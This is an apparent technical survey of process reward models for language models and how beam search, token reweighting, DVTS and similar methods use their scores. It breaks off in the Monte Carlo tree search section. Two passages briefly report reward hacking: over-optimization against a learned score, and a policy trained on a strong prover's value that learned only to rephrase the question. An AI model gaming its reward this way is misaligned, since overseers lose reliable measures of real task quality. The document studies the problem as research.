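# Process reward models for partial responses: guiding language-model search without human step labels

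## Partial responses, reward models and guided search

A process reward model (PRM) is a neural network that scores a language model's partial responses. A search procedure can use these scores to decide which responses to continue and which to drop. Researchers developed PRMs mainly for mathematics, where solutions have many steps and an early error can invalidate the steps after it, but they also use similar methods for dialogue and summarization. Training data is hard to get because judging a partial response takes time and often expertise, so most methods learn the scores from a signal that is easier to obtain.

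### Tokens, prefixes and steps

A language model produces text in tokens, each usually a word or a fragment of one. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The decoding program draws one, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text, until it draws a special token that ends the response. The probability of a whole response $y$ with $T$ tokens is therefore a product,

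$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

in which $y_{<t}$ stands for all the response tokens before position $t$.

A prefix is everything the model has generated up to some token. A completion is a continuation sampled from a prefix to the end of the response. One prefix has many possible completions, good and bad, so it isn't obvious what its score should measure. It could measure, for example, whether the reasoning is correct so far or how likely the response is to end well. In mathematical work, the scorer usually assigns a score only at the end of a step, meaning a line or paragraph of reasoning.

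In ordinary sampling, a language model doesn't revise what it has already written, so a wrong equation in the second line stays in the context for every later line. Developers can train the model further to make fewer errors, or they can leave it frozen and search among its possible outputs. The frozen model, which proposes the text, is called the base model. Search takes more computation per response, but one scorer can guide many base models without retraining them. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) stress this advantage in *Weak-to-Strong Search*.

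### Outcome and process reward models

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual design of a reward model as a language model with a small extra layer that turns the network's internal state into a single number. The number's meaning depends on the training data.

For chat or summaries there is normally no answer key, so the data are comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing $p_i = e^{r_i}$ turns this into $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the scores by maximum likelihood then amounts to minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss,

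$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^w) - r(x, y^l)\big),$$

averaged over all pairs, with $y^w$ the preferred response and $y^l$ the other one. If the two scores are equal, the model predicts a coin flip and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding the same constant to both changes nothing, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself, and the loss doesn't tie the scores for one prompt to those for another. This does little harm to a search, which compares candidates for a single prompt. The more serious gap is that the loss uses only the score at the last token of a finished response, not what the network would output halfway through.

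Where a program can check the final answer, as in most mathematics benchmarks, comparisons are unnecessary. Each response gets an outcome label $c$, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the network learns to output a probability of correctness $q$ by minimizing the cross-entropy $-[c \log q + (1-c)\log(1-q)]$. Lambert reserves the name outcome reward model (ORM) for these networks and treats preference models as a separate class. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the name for preference models too. Below, ORM means any model that learns to score whole responses. Some ORMs output a number at every token, as the early verifiers for grade-school word problems did, but every token in a response then has the same training target, the outcome label of the whole response.

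A PRM learns from targets that can differ from step to step. In the simplest version each step $i$ of a solution has its own label $c_i$, and the loss adds up the same cross-entropy over the steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i} \big[c_i \log q_i + (1-c_i)\log(1-q_i)\big].$$

Here $q_i$ is the network's output after it has read the problem and the solution up to and including step $i$. Some datasets have three labels (good, neutral, bad) instead of two. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tried both and found little difference. A PRM can also learn from pairs of partial solutions, using the Bradley-Terry loss (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Process Reward Models*).

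### The search loop

Reward-guided search is decoding in which a reward model repeatedly selects among candidate continuations. Nearly all the versions that keep or drop whole candidates share one loop, which Xie and colleagues write out in general form:

1. Start with $W$ copies of the empty prefix.
2. From each unfinished prefix, sample $K$ continuations from the base model, each one segment long.
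3. Score all the longer prefixes that result.
4. Keep the $W$ with the highest scores and discard the rest.
5. Repeat from the second step until every kept prefix is a finished response, then return the one with the highest score.

The segment can be a token, a fixed number of tokens (a chunk), a sentence or the whole response. Zhou and colleagues point out that familiar methods are special cases of the loop.

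| Method | Prefixes kept | Continuations per prefix | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level beam search | $W$ | every token in the vocabulary | one token |
| Chunk-level beam search | $W$ | $K$ samples | $L$ tokens |
| Sentence- or step-level search | $W$ | $K$ samples | up to the next sentence or step boundary |
| Best-of-N | 1 | $N$ samples | the whole response |

Best-of-N, in the last row, goes through the loop once. The base model writes $N$ finished responses, the reward model scores each, and the method returns the one with the highest score. An ORM is enough for this, since no prefix needs a score. A PRM also works if its step scores are first combined into a single number. Wang and colleagues use the lowest step score.

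Suppose every response is 200 tokens long. Best-of-16 generates 16 × 200 = 3,200 tokens and calls the reward model 16 times. A chunk-level search with $W = 4$, $K = 4$ and 20-token chunks runs for ten rounds and generates 16 chunks in each. It also generates 3,200 tokens, but it calls the reward model 160 times. The extra scoring lets the search abandon bad starts after each round and use the tokens on better ones, whereas Best-of-16 finishes every response it starts. This is useful only if scores at 20 or 40 tokens help predict how the response will turn out. If the scores are close to noise, the search will discard good beginnings at random, and if they are wrong in a consistent way, it will discard good beginnings systematically.

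Shorter chunks and more candidates increase the scorer's influence. Zhou and colleagues warn that this can lead to over-optimization, in which the search selects so strongly for a learned score that true quality suffers. Sampling only a few continuations from the base model gives some protection, because text with very low probability under that model rarely appears among them, however highly the reward model would score it. A search over every token in the vocabulary lacks this filter unless the score also includes the base model's probability.

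### Why human step labels are scarce

The obvious way to train a PRM is to have people label the steps. Lightman and colleagues did this on a large scale at OpenAI in 2023. Their labelers read model-written solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and marked individual steps as correct, neutral or incorrect. The dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 step labels. Using a reward model trained on these labels, the system solved 78% of a representative subset of the MATH test problems, and training on step labels worked clearly better than training on outcome labels. PRM800K has been a standard resource ever since, partly because few people have wanted to pay for a similar dataset.

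The expense grows with the difficulty of the problems, as the construction of a later test set, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), showed. *ProcessBench* measures whether a model can find the earliest wrong step in a mathematical solution, or recognize that there is none, across 3,400 solutions of grade-school to Olympiad difficulty. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one, so a model that accepts every solution scores zero.

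The annotators for ProcessBench had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an examination, but they hesitated so much over problems they couldn't readily solve that Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three people labeled each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The team discarded any solution on which no three of the five agreed, which removed about 30% of the material. Even among the remaining solutions, the first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed ones from Omni-MATH, the hardest source, compared with 95.9% of the correct ones from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

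Some of the difficulty comes from the task itself and would remain even with perfect annotators. If a solution computes $x = 2$ where the right value is 3, the next five lines may follow correctly from $x = 2$. Whether those lines count as "correct" is a matter of convention, so ProcessBench labels only the earliest error. Solutions also have no natural step boundaries. Some models put a blank line after every formula and others put several deductions in one paragraph, so the ProcessBench team had another language model redo the paragraph breaks before annotation began.

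Labeling steps by hand still takes a lot of work. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step judgments on frontier-level mathematics, annotators, most of them with advanced graduate education, labeled steps with the help of official solutions, and the labels then went through three rounds of human review. The process took more than 500 hours. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), a system for checking natural-language proofs, step labels in the field still come mostly from human annotators or from the outcomes of sampled continuations.

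When ProcessBench was released, a PRM trained with a substitute for scarce human step labels did much worse on it than one trained with human labels. A 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on the human-labelled PRM800K reached an average F1 of 56.5, while Math-Shepherd, whose labels came from sampled completions, reached 31.5. The two PRMs started from different language models, so the labels may not account for the whole gap. But in September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still reported that a PRM with large-scale step supervision had the best overall ProcessBench result, ahead of the paper's own method, and that a PRM that learned from pseudo-labels scored very low.

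### Three meanings of "without human annotation"

Many papers on PRMs advertise that they need no human annotation. The phrase covers three quite different situations.

In the mildest sense of "without human step labels", people don't label steps but still compare whole responses. Xie and colleagues describe their method as free of human annotation. No one judges partial responses for it, but its dialogue experiments start from HH-RLHF, a dataset of response pairs in which people marked the one they preferred. The method cuts those pairs into prefixes and applies the same preference to them.

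Math-Shepherd goes further and uses no human judgments of responses. It requires a known correct answer for every training problem, against which a program can compare the model's answers. This requirement is easy to meet for benchmark mathematics but prohibitive for tasks such as giving advice or writing essays. An answer key also gives only indirect evidence about steps. Even so, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), which introduced the term ORM, reports that the ORM's predictions agreed better with step-level labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. The paper cautions that this may be specific to the domain, because wrong reasoning rarely leads to the right answer in such problems. Results on harder problems support this caution. Among ProcessBench solutions with a correct final answer, annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those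 from GSM8K and 51.8% of those from the harder Omni-MATH.

In the strictest sense, training without human step labels also rules out preferences and answer keys. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) derive their training signal from the probabilities that a language model assigns to marking a step correct or incorrect. They use the solutions in PRM800K but none of its labels. They also report that the model supplying the probabilities had not learned from step-correctness labels in post-training. It was still an ordinary instruction-following model, so "unsupervised" describes how the PRM was trained, but not everything used to train the underlying model.

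The training methods follow below in this order: human preferences first, then known answers, then neither.

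## What the score of a partial response should measure

Before training a PRM, developers have to decide what its score should mean. Researchers have proposed several targets, which can rank the same two prefixes in opposite orders. Suppose the base model's completions of prefix A earn a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, while every completion of prefix B earns 0.6. The target determines whether a search should keep A or B.

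### Correct so far, or likely to end well

PRMs trained on human step labels look backward, at whether the steps written so far are correct. If $q_i$ is the estimated probability that step $i$ is correct, Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, follow Lightman and colleagues in scoring a prefix of $k$ steps by the product

$$C = \prod_{i=1}^{k} q_i.$$

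The product shrinks as a solution gets longer. If every $q_i$ is 0.95, ten steps score 0.60 and twenty score 0.36. This is harmless when a search compares prefixes with the same number of steps, but it penalizes long finished solutions relative to short ones. The product also doesn't reward progress. A solution that restates the problem four times can score close to 1 because it contains no error. The product can't be computed for A and B, because the example specifies only how they end.

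The value looks forward. It is the expected final reward when a given model, here the base model $p$, completes the prefix:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y_{>t} \sim p(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\big[r(x, y)\big].$$

Here $y_{\le t}$ is the prefix up to token $t$ and $y_{>t}$ is the rest of the response. A has value 0.5 and B has value 0.6. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value is the probability that the model will finish with the right answer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines process rewards this way and distinguishes PRMs that estimate this probability from "step judges" that look for local errors.

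The value of a prefix depends on the model that completes it. A strong model may correct an error that a weaker one would build on, so the same prefix can have a high value for the strong model and a low value for the weaker one. The value also doesn't measure whether the reasoning is valid. A prefix with a faulty step scores well if its completions tend to reach the right answer anyway, and the ProcessBench annotations suggest that this is common on hard problems.

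In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) deliberately accept trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps. They argue that the search exists to find correct final answers, and that a model may have to write such steps to reach one. That seems right for someone who only needs the answer, but it is a poor choice for someone who will read the solution and rely on its argument.

### Best completion and soft value

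A search that wants the highest reward might ignore the average and ask how good the best possible completion is:

$$M(x, y_{\le t}) = \max_{y_{>t}} r(x, y).$$

This gives 1 for A and 0.6 for B, the reverse of the order by value. The soft value lies between the two:

$$S(x, y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y_{>t} \sim p}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big].$$

The exponential gives high rewards extra weight in the average, and the temperature $\beta$ controls how much. For A at $\beta = 0.25$, the two outcomes contribute $e^4 \approx 54.6$ and $e^0 = 1$. Their average is 27.8, its logarithm is 3.33, and multiplying by 0.25 gives a soft value of 0.83. At $\beta = 2$ the same calculation gives 0.56. B's reward never varies, so its soft value is 0.6 at every temperature, and A ranks above B only when $\beta$ is below about 1.2. The soft value approaches the ordinary value as $\beta$ grows, and approaches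 the best-completion score, restricted to completions the base model could produce, as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero.

| Target | Prefix A | Prefix B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
| Best completion | 1 | 0.6 | A |
| Soft value, $\beta = 0.25$ | 0.83 | 0.6 | A |
| Soft value, $\beta = 2$ | 0.56 | 0.6 | B |

Value and soft value can rank prefixes differently only when rewards are graded, such as those from a preference model. If rewards are only 0 or 1 and the success probability is $q$, the value is $q$ and the soft value is $\beta \log\big(1 + q(e^{1/\beta} - 1)\big)$. The soft value increases with $q$, so both targets rank prefixes in the same order. The best-completion score is almost useless with these rewards because it equals 1 for every prefix from which a right answer is still possible. That includes most prefixes that contain an error, since the model could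 always write that the last line was wrong and start again.

### The score that samples exactly

Many guided-decoding methods don't aim for the single best response. They aim to sample from a version of the base model that leans towards high reward:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This reward-tilted distribution is the one that maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. A small $\beta$ makes departures from the base model cheap.

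The formula concerns whole responses, but a language model writes one token at a time, so a decoder needs the next-token probabilities that would produce $p^*$. Let

$$G(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y_{>t} \sim p}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big],$$

so that the soft value is $\beta \log G$. The probability of a prefix under $p^*$ is the sum over all responses that begin with it:

$$p^*(y_{\le t} \mid x) = \frac{p(y_{\le t} \mid x)}{Z(x)} \sum_{y_{>t}} p(y_{>t} \mid x, y_{\le t}) \exp(r(x,y)/\beta) = \frac{p(y_{\le t} \mid x)\, G(x, y_{\le t})}{Z(x)}.$$

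Dividing this by the same expression for the prefix one token shorter cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves

$$p^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \frac{G(x, y_{\le t})}{G(x, y_{<t})}.$$

Because the denominator is the same for every candidate token, a decoder can multiply each token's base probability by $G$, rescale the results to add up to 1, and sample a token. In logarithms, this adds the soft value, multiplied by a guidance weight $w = 1/\beta$, to the base model's log-probability. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) prove the identity in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* for any non-negative function of the response in place of $\exp(r/\beta)$, and credit the observation to earlier work by Yang and Klein.

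Suppose the base model is equally likely to write A or B, and $\beta = 0.25$. Then $G$ is 27.8 for A and $e^{2.4} \approx 11.0$ for B, so the decoder should choose A with probability 0.72. Weighting the three possible whole responses directly gives the same probability. With the ordinary value at the same guidance weight, the factors would be $e^2 \approx 7.4$ for A and 11.0 for B, and A's probability would drop to 0.40. With the best-completion score, the factors would be 54.6 and 11.0, and A's probability would rise to 0.83.

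The value always underrates prefixes with uncertain endings, because exponentiating an average gives less than averaging the exponentials whenever outcomes vary. The best-completion score overrates the same prefixes because it counts the best ending as certain. Step correctness has no fixed relation to the final reward, so scoring by it can err in either direction.

When rewards are 0 or 1, the ordinary value is the exact guide for one common goal, which is to sample the base model's correct responses in proportion to how often it writes them. The reward then replaces $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $G$ becomes the probability of success. The decoder must multiply the base model's probability by $G$, which means adding $\log G$, not $G$, to the log-probability.

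A toy task from Rohatgi and colleagues shows how much exact scores can help. The base model generates each letter uniformly at random from a, b and c, and a response is correct if it contains no c. At 50 letters, an unguided sampler needs about 640 million attempts on average to produce one correct response. A prefix of $t$ letters has success probability $(2/3)^{50-t}$ if it contains no c, and zero otherwise. Multiplying each next letter's probability by the success probability of the resulting prefix rules out c and leaves a and b equally likely, so the decoder produces a correct response on the first attempt. This assumes exact scores, and small errors can compound over a long response.

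### When only the highest reward counts

Sampling from the tilted distribution does not maximize reward, because the distribution also stays near the base model. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two possible responses. The base model writes the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and the user's utility is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. At $\beta = 1$, exact sampling with the true utility as reward produces the better response only 23% of the time, for an average utility of 1.23. Exact sampling with rewards of 0 and 3 instead raises the average utility to 1.69.

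If only the reward matters, the best-completion score is the right guide for a search that keeps the top-scoring prefixes. At every step, at least one next token preserves the best reachable reward, so even a search that keeps a single prefix will end at an optimal response, provided it considers every possible next token.

The value gives no such guarantee, even when it is exact. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case with 20 binary tokens and a base model that picks each one uniformly at random. A response that starts with 1 always has a reward of 1/512. A response that starts with 0 has a reward of 1 if its last ten tokens are all 0, and otherwise 0. For the first ten tokens, prefixes that start with 0 have value 1/1024, half that of prefixes that start with 1. Beam search guided by value therefore discards all of them by the tenth token, even if it keeps 512 prefixes, and ends with a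 reward of 1/512. Sampling in proportion to base probability times reward, guided by the same value, gets a reward of at least 1/3 on average, because it gives prefixes with lower value a share of the probability instead of discarding them.

A low temperature $\beta$ is of limited help when the best completion is rare. If that completion has reward $r_{\max}$ and probability $\rho$ under the base model, the soft value is only guaranteed to be at least $r_{\max} - \beta \log(1/\rho)$. In a variant of the same construction, the safe branch gives a reward of 0.5 and the other has a 1-in-1,024 chance of giving a reward of 1. The soft value is then higher for the safe branch until $\beta$ falls below about 0.07.

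Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, take this as a reason to drop the value. In their counterexample, one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The values are 0 and 4, so a search guided by value discards the only prefix that can lead to the best response. They argue that a score meant to improve on the base model shouldn't depend on what that model would do next. They train a reward model, FaRMA, to satisfy the recursion $M(x, y_{\le t}) = \max_{y_{t+1}} M(x, y_{\le t+1})$, so they don't have to enumerate all completions.

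The argument holds for a search that can find the good ending once it has reached the right prefix. In practice, a search usually samples only a few continuations from the base model, so if the ending worth 6 had a probability of one in a million instead of one half, the prefix that guarantees 4 would be the better choice. The maximum is also taken over text that the base model would almost never write, where we have the least reason to trust a learned reward.

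### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues criticize the value from another direction. A search that ranks prefixes by value mixes up the quality of the latest step with the quality of whatever came before it. Their alternative is progress, the change in value that a step brings, which reinforcement learning calls the advantage:

$$\Delta^{\mu}(s_k) = V^{\mu}(x, s_1, \dots, s_k) - V^{\mu}(x, s_1, \dots, s_{k-1}).$$

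Here $s_k$ is the $k$-th step and $\mu$ is the model whose completions define the value. For two steps that continue the same prefix, subtracting the earlier value changes nothing, and progress under the base model ranks them exactly as value does. The two can differ only across prefixes. Suppose A grew from a prefix with value 0.3 and B from one with value 0.7. A's last step then gained 0.2 and B's lost 0.1. Setlur and colleagues add the two kinds of score, ranking candidates by

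$$V^{p} + \alpha\, \Delta^{\mu},$$

where $V^p$ is the value under the base model. With $\alpha = 1$ and base-model completions for both terms, A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.5.

If the search could keep only one prefix, B would be the right choice because it is more likely to succeed. But A can be the better choice when the search keeps several prefixes, because it can benefit from spreading them out. Ranking by value alone tends to fill every place with descendants of one prefix that scored well early, while ranking by progress gives a recently improved line of reasoning a chance to stay in the search. Whether this improves results has to be tested, since the definition of progress doesn't guarantee it.

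Setlur and colleagues also propose that $\mu$, which they call the prover, should not be the base model. If the base model almost never solves a problem, its value is near zero before and after every step, and so is the progress. A very strong prover fails in the opposite way because it can solve the problem from any prefix, even one that only restates the question. When Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's value as a reward for reinforcement learning, the trained model only rephrased the question.

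A convenient prover of intermediate strength is the base model with Best-of-$K$. If it can recognize a right answer, it succeeds with probability $1 - (1-q)^K$, where $q$ is the base model's own success probability. If a step raises $q$ from 0.05 to 0.15, the progress is 0.10 under the base model itself, 0.29 under Best-of-4, 0.19 under Best-of-32 and about 0.001 under Best-of-128. According to their theoretical analysis, a prover should separate the base model's possible steps clearly, and its judgments should not conflict too much with the base model's own prospects. A prover can meet both conditions without being the stronger model.

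The researchers fine-tuned Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH and trained a network, the process advantage verifier, to predict progress under a Best-of-4 prover. Beam search with the combined score was more than 8% more accurate than Best-of-N with an ORM. It matched Best-of-128 with a tenth of the compute for the two smaller models and a fifth for the largest, though the paper's abstract gives a smaller saving of 1.5 to 5 times. Beam search with the combined score was also 8 times as efficient as beam search on value alone, and its surviving candidates more often included a correct one. This second comparison is more informative because it isolates the progress term.

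The prover results fit the theory fairly well. For the 2-billion model, Best-of-4 was a better prover than Best-of-2 or Best-of-32. When the three models served as provers for one another, the 27-billion model gained more from the 9-billion prover than from itself. These results come from one family of models on one mathematics dataset, so a Best-of-4 prover is more a sensible starting point than a general rule.

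### Combining backward and forward scores

Chen and colleagues compared a step-correctness scorer with a value model on PRMBench, a test of finding wrong steps. The step scorer was better at detecting errors in early steps, and the value model was better in later ones. A plausible reason for the value model's early weakness is that a solution can often recover from an early error, so the chance of success may hardly change, while an error near the end usually decides the outcome.

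Their model, BiRM, has two output layers on one network. One predicts whether each step is correct, using labels from the language model DeepSeek-V3, and the other predicts the value, using labels from sampled completions. At search time the score of a prefix is

$$f = g + \lambda h,$$

where $g$ combines the step scores so far, $h$ is the value and $\lambda$ is a weight. BiRM detected errors better than either single scorer at every stage. In beam search on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, with Llama 3.1 8B and 100 samples per round, it reached 46.1%, against 42.3% for the step scorer and 41.1% for an ORM. On the easier GSM8K the gain over the ORM was sometimes as small as 0.1 points. The beam-search comparison has no separate PRM trained on sampled completions, but Best-of-512 does: with Qwen2.5 7B on MATH-500, BiRM scored 63.4%, a Math-Shepherd-style value model 60.4% and the step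 scorer 58.4%.

Some of the gain may come from tuning. Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ separately for each base model and test set, anywhere from 1.0 to 3.5, while the single-score methods had no such parameter to tune. They justify the sum by analogy with A*, a path-finding algorithm that adds the distance already covered to an estimate of the distance remaining. Those two distances are separate parts of one total, but the two scores here overlap, because an error already in the partial response lowers the chance of success and a perfect value would fully reflect it. If reaching the right answer is the only goal, the backward score can help only to the extent that the learned value is wrong.

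## How search algorithms use the scores

Some search algorithms use the size of a score, some use only its rank among the competing prefixes, and some compare it with a threshold. A scorer that works well in one algorithm can therefore fail in another.

### Reweighting the next token

Token reweighting changes the base model's probabilities before the decoder picks each token. For a candidate token $v$ after the prefix $y_{<t}$, the decoder computes

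$$\log p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + w\, s(x, y_{<t}, v),$$

where $s$ is the score of the prefix with $v$ appended and $w$ is the guidance weight. It then takes the token with the highest total, or turns the totals back into probabilities and samples.

Suppose two tokens have base probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and scores 0.2 and 0.8, and $w = 2$. The decoder multiplies 0.6 by $e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$ and 0.4 by $e^{1.6} \approx 4.95$, which gives 0.90 and 1.98. It then rescales these to add up to 1, giving about 0.31 and 0.69, so the token that was less likely under the base model is now more likely. To save computation, the decoder usually scores only the $k$ most likely tokens, often 10 or 20, which also excludes very improbable ones.

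Deng and Raffel (2023) use the sampling version in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to predict a text's toxicity or sentiment label from every prefix of the text. In the toxicity test, GPT-2 Large wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, and a toxicity classifier scored them from 0 to 1. The most toxic of the 25 scored 0.384 on average without guidance, 0.148 at a weight of $w = 100$ and 0.099 at $w = 300$. The text also became less natural as the weight increased, with perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another language model, rising from 11.3 to 13.7 and then to 20.0.

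*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) mostly takes the top-scoring token, using scores from an ordinary reward model trained on whole responses. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on HH-RLHF prompts, average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding without a reward. That figure comes from the same reward model that guided the decoder, so it is weak evidence of better text. GPT-4, a somewhat more independent judge, rated the guided responses at least as good as the greedy ones in 64.33% of comparisons. As $w$, the weight on the reward, increased, average reward rose and then fell, even though the decoder was selecting for that reward. This can happen because a token that gives the current prefix a high score need not lead to a high-scoring response.

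The decoder adds the weighted score to a log-probability, so doubling every score has the same effect as doubling $w$, and a weight chosen for one scorer is a poor guide to the weight another needs. Deng and Raffel's scores lie between 0 and 1 and need weights in the tens or hundreds, while Khanov and colleagues use 1.5 with unbounded rewards. Even with a fixed scorer, the useful range of weights can be narrow. In a summarization test with ten candidate tokens in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024), average reward was about 0 at a weight of 0.5, 3.88 at 1.5 and 2.0, and 2.65 at 2.5. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) used ARGS as a baseline with a weight of 1.0 for HH-RLHF and 0.5 for four other benchmarks.

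Token reweighting samples exactly from the reward-tilted distribution only if the score is the soft value and $w = 1/\beta$. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes token-level guidance as a heuristic because the exact next-token probabilities are intractable to compute, so existing methods don't match them.

The scorer should also split text into the same tokens as the base model. GPT-2 Small, used as the scorer, shares its vocabulary with GPT-2 Large but not with LLaMA. At $w = 100$, it lowered the toxicity measure for LLaMA 7B only from 0.338 to 0.221, and Deng and Raffel suspect that the mismatch distorted the scores.

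### Beam search and separate subtrees

Chunk-level beam search keeps the $W$ highest-scoring prefixes in each round. It uses only the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves the search unchanged. But the scores must correctly rank prefixes that began differently, as well as continuations of the same prefix.

Xie and colleagues prove that such a search finds the highest-reward response at any segment length if the scores satisfy a condition called score consistency. Under this condition, if one whole response scores at least as high as another, every prefix of the first must score at least as high as the prefix of the same length from the second. This is very demanding. In the earlier example, prefix A has completions that earn 1 or 0, and prefix B has completions that earn 0.6. A must score at least as high as B because 1 is more than 0.6, but B must also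 score at least as high as A because 0.6 is more than 0. The two prefixes must therefore tie, which doesn't help the search choose between them. The best-completion score is a more workable ideal, since it only has to keep the prefixes of a best response at the top.

Beam search can also lose variety. Suppose it keeps two candidates per round, and the candidates from one opening score 0.90 and 0.85 while those from another score 0.60 and 0.50. It keeps the first two and permanently drops the second opening. Diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) divides the budget among independent subtrees at the start and, in the usual version, keeps the best continuation within each, so here it would keep the candidates scoring 0.90 and 0.60. With 16 candidates per round and four per subtree, DVTS runs four subtrees and keeps all of them to the end. Until the search compares the finished responses, the scorer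 only has to rank continuations of the same prefix correctly.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) cites earlier results in which DVTS did better than beam search on easy and medium problems when the budget was large. Better use of the scores may not explain every such gain. In *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B did best with many subtrees and only two candidates in each. The paper attributes this to varied openings, which led to fewer answers with unreadable formatting. DVTS also doesn't require a PRM, and *Guided by Gut* (2025) runs it with scores based on the language model's own confidence.

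### Accepting or rejecting a segment

Instead of comparing several candidates, a search can judge one at a time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, call their version CARDS. The base model writes until it becomes uncertain about the next token, and the decoder treats that point as the end of a segment. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

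$$H = -\sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The entropy is 0.06 if one token has probability 0.99 and another 0.01, and 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely. The idea is that a language model is usually confident in the middle of a phrase and less confident at the start of a new one. A limit, such as 32 tokens, keeps segments from getting too long.

The reward model then scores the response so far, including the new segment. If the score $r$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, the decoder accepts the segment. Otherwise it accepts the segment with probability $\exp((r-\tau)/\beta)$. If it rejects the segment, the base model writes another from the same place. With $\tau = 2$ and $\beta = 0.7$, a score of 1.3 gives a 37% chance of acceptance. The threshold starts a little above the score of the prompt alone and rises linearly towards a target for the finished response, since longer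 prefixes tend to score higher.

This saves computation when the first segment is good enough, and the paper reports about 70% less decoding time than existing methods. But the threshold relies on the absolute level of the score, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't make meaningful. If the reward model gives low scores to all responses to one prompt, the same target will cause many more rejections for that prompt than for others. Starting the threshold from the prompt's own score only partly corrects for this.

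CARDS also relies on a whole-response reward model to score complete segments sensibly. Li and colleagues found that these scores correlated strongly with the final reward on HH-RLHF. *TreeBoN* (2024) tested responses longer than 128 tokens, which it says CARDS did not cover. It found that when the prefix was a third of the response, its score correlated little with the final reward, even if the prefix ended at a natural boundary. Segmentation may therefore help with short replies without solving the problem for long ones.

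A threshold can also come from the scores themselves. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, keep sampling possible next steps until another sample is no longer worth its cost $c$. The stopping threshold $m^*$ solves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, f - m^*)\big] = c,$$

where $f$ is the PRM score of a new sample. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $c$ were 0.05, the threshold would be 0.68, and the search would accept the first step that scored higher. In practice the distribution is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it from the scores it has seen. Across 23 sets of mathematics problems, this reached 70.5% accuracy with a constant cost and 71.4% with a changing one. Simply sampling six steps and keeping the best reached 71.6%. A clever stopping rule adds little if the highest-scoring step isn't reliably the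 best one.

### Monte Carlo tree search

The methods so far move forward and never return to a prefix they have dropped. Monte Carlo tree search keeps all its prefixes in a tree and can go back to any of them. It repeats four phases until the budget runs out:

1. Selection: start at the prompt and follow promising branches down to a prefix that the search has not yet expanded.
2. Expansion: sample several next steps from the base model and add them to the tree.
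3. Rollout: let the base model complete the response from one of the new prefixes.
4. Backpropagation: score the finished response, and update the average score and visit count of every prefix on the path back to the prompt.

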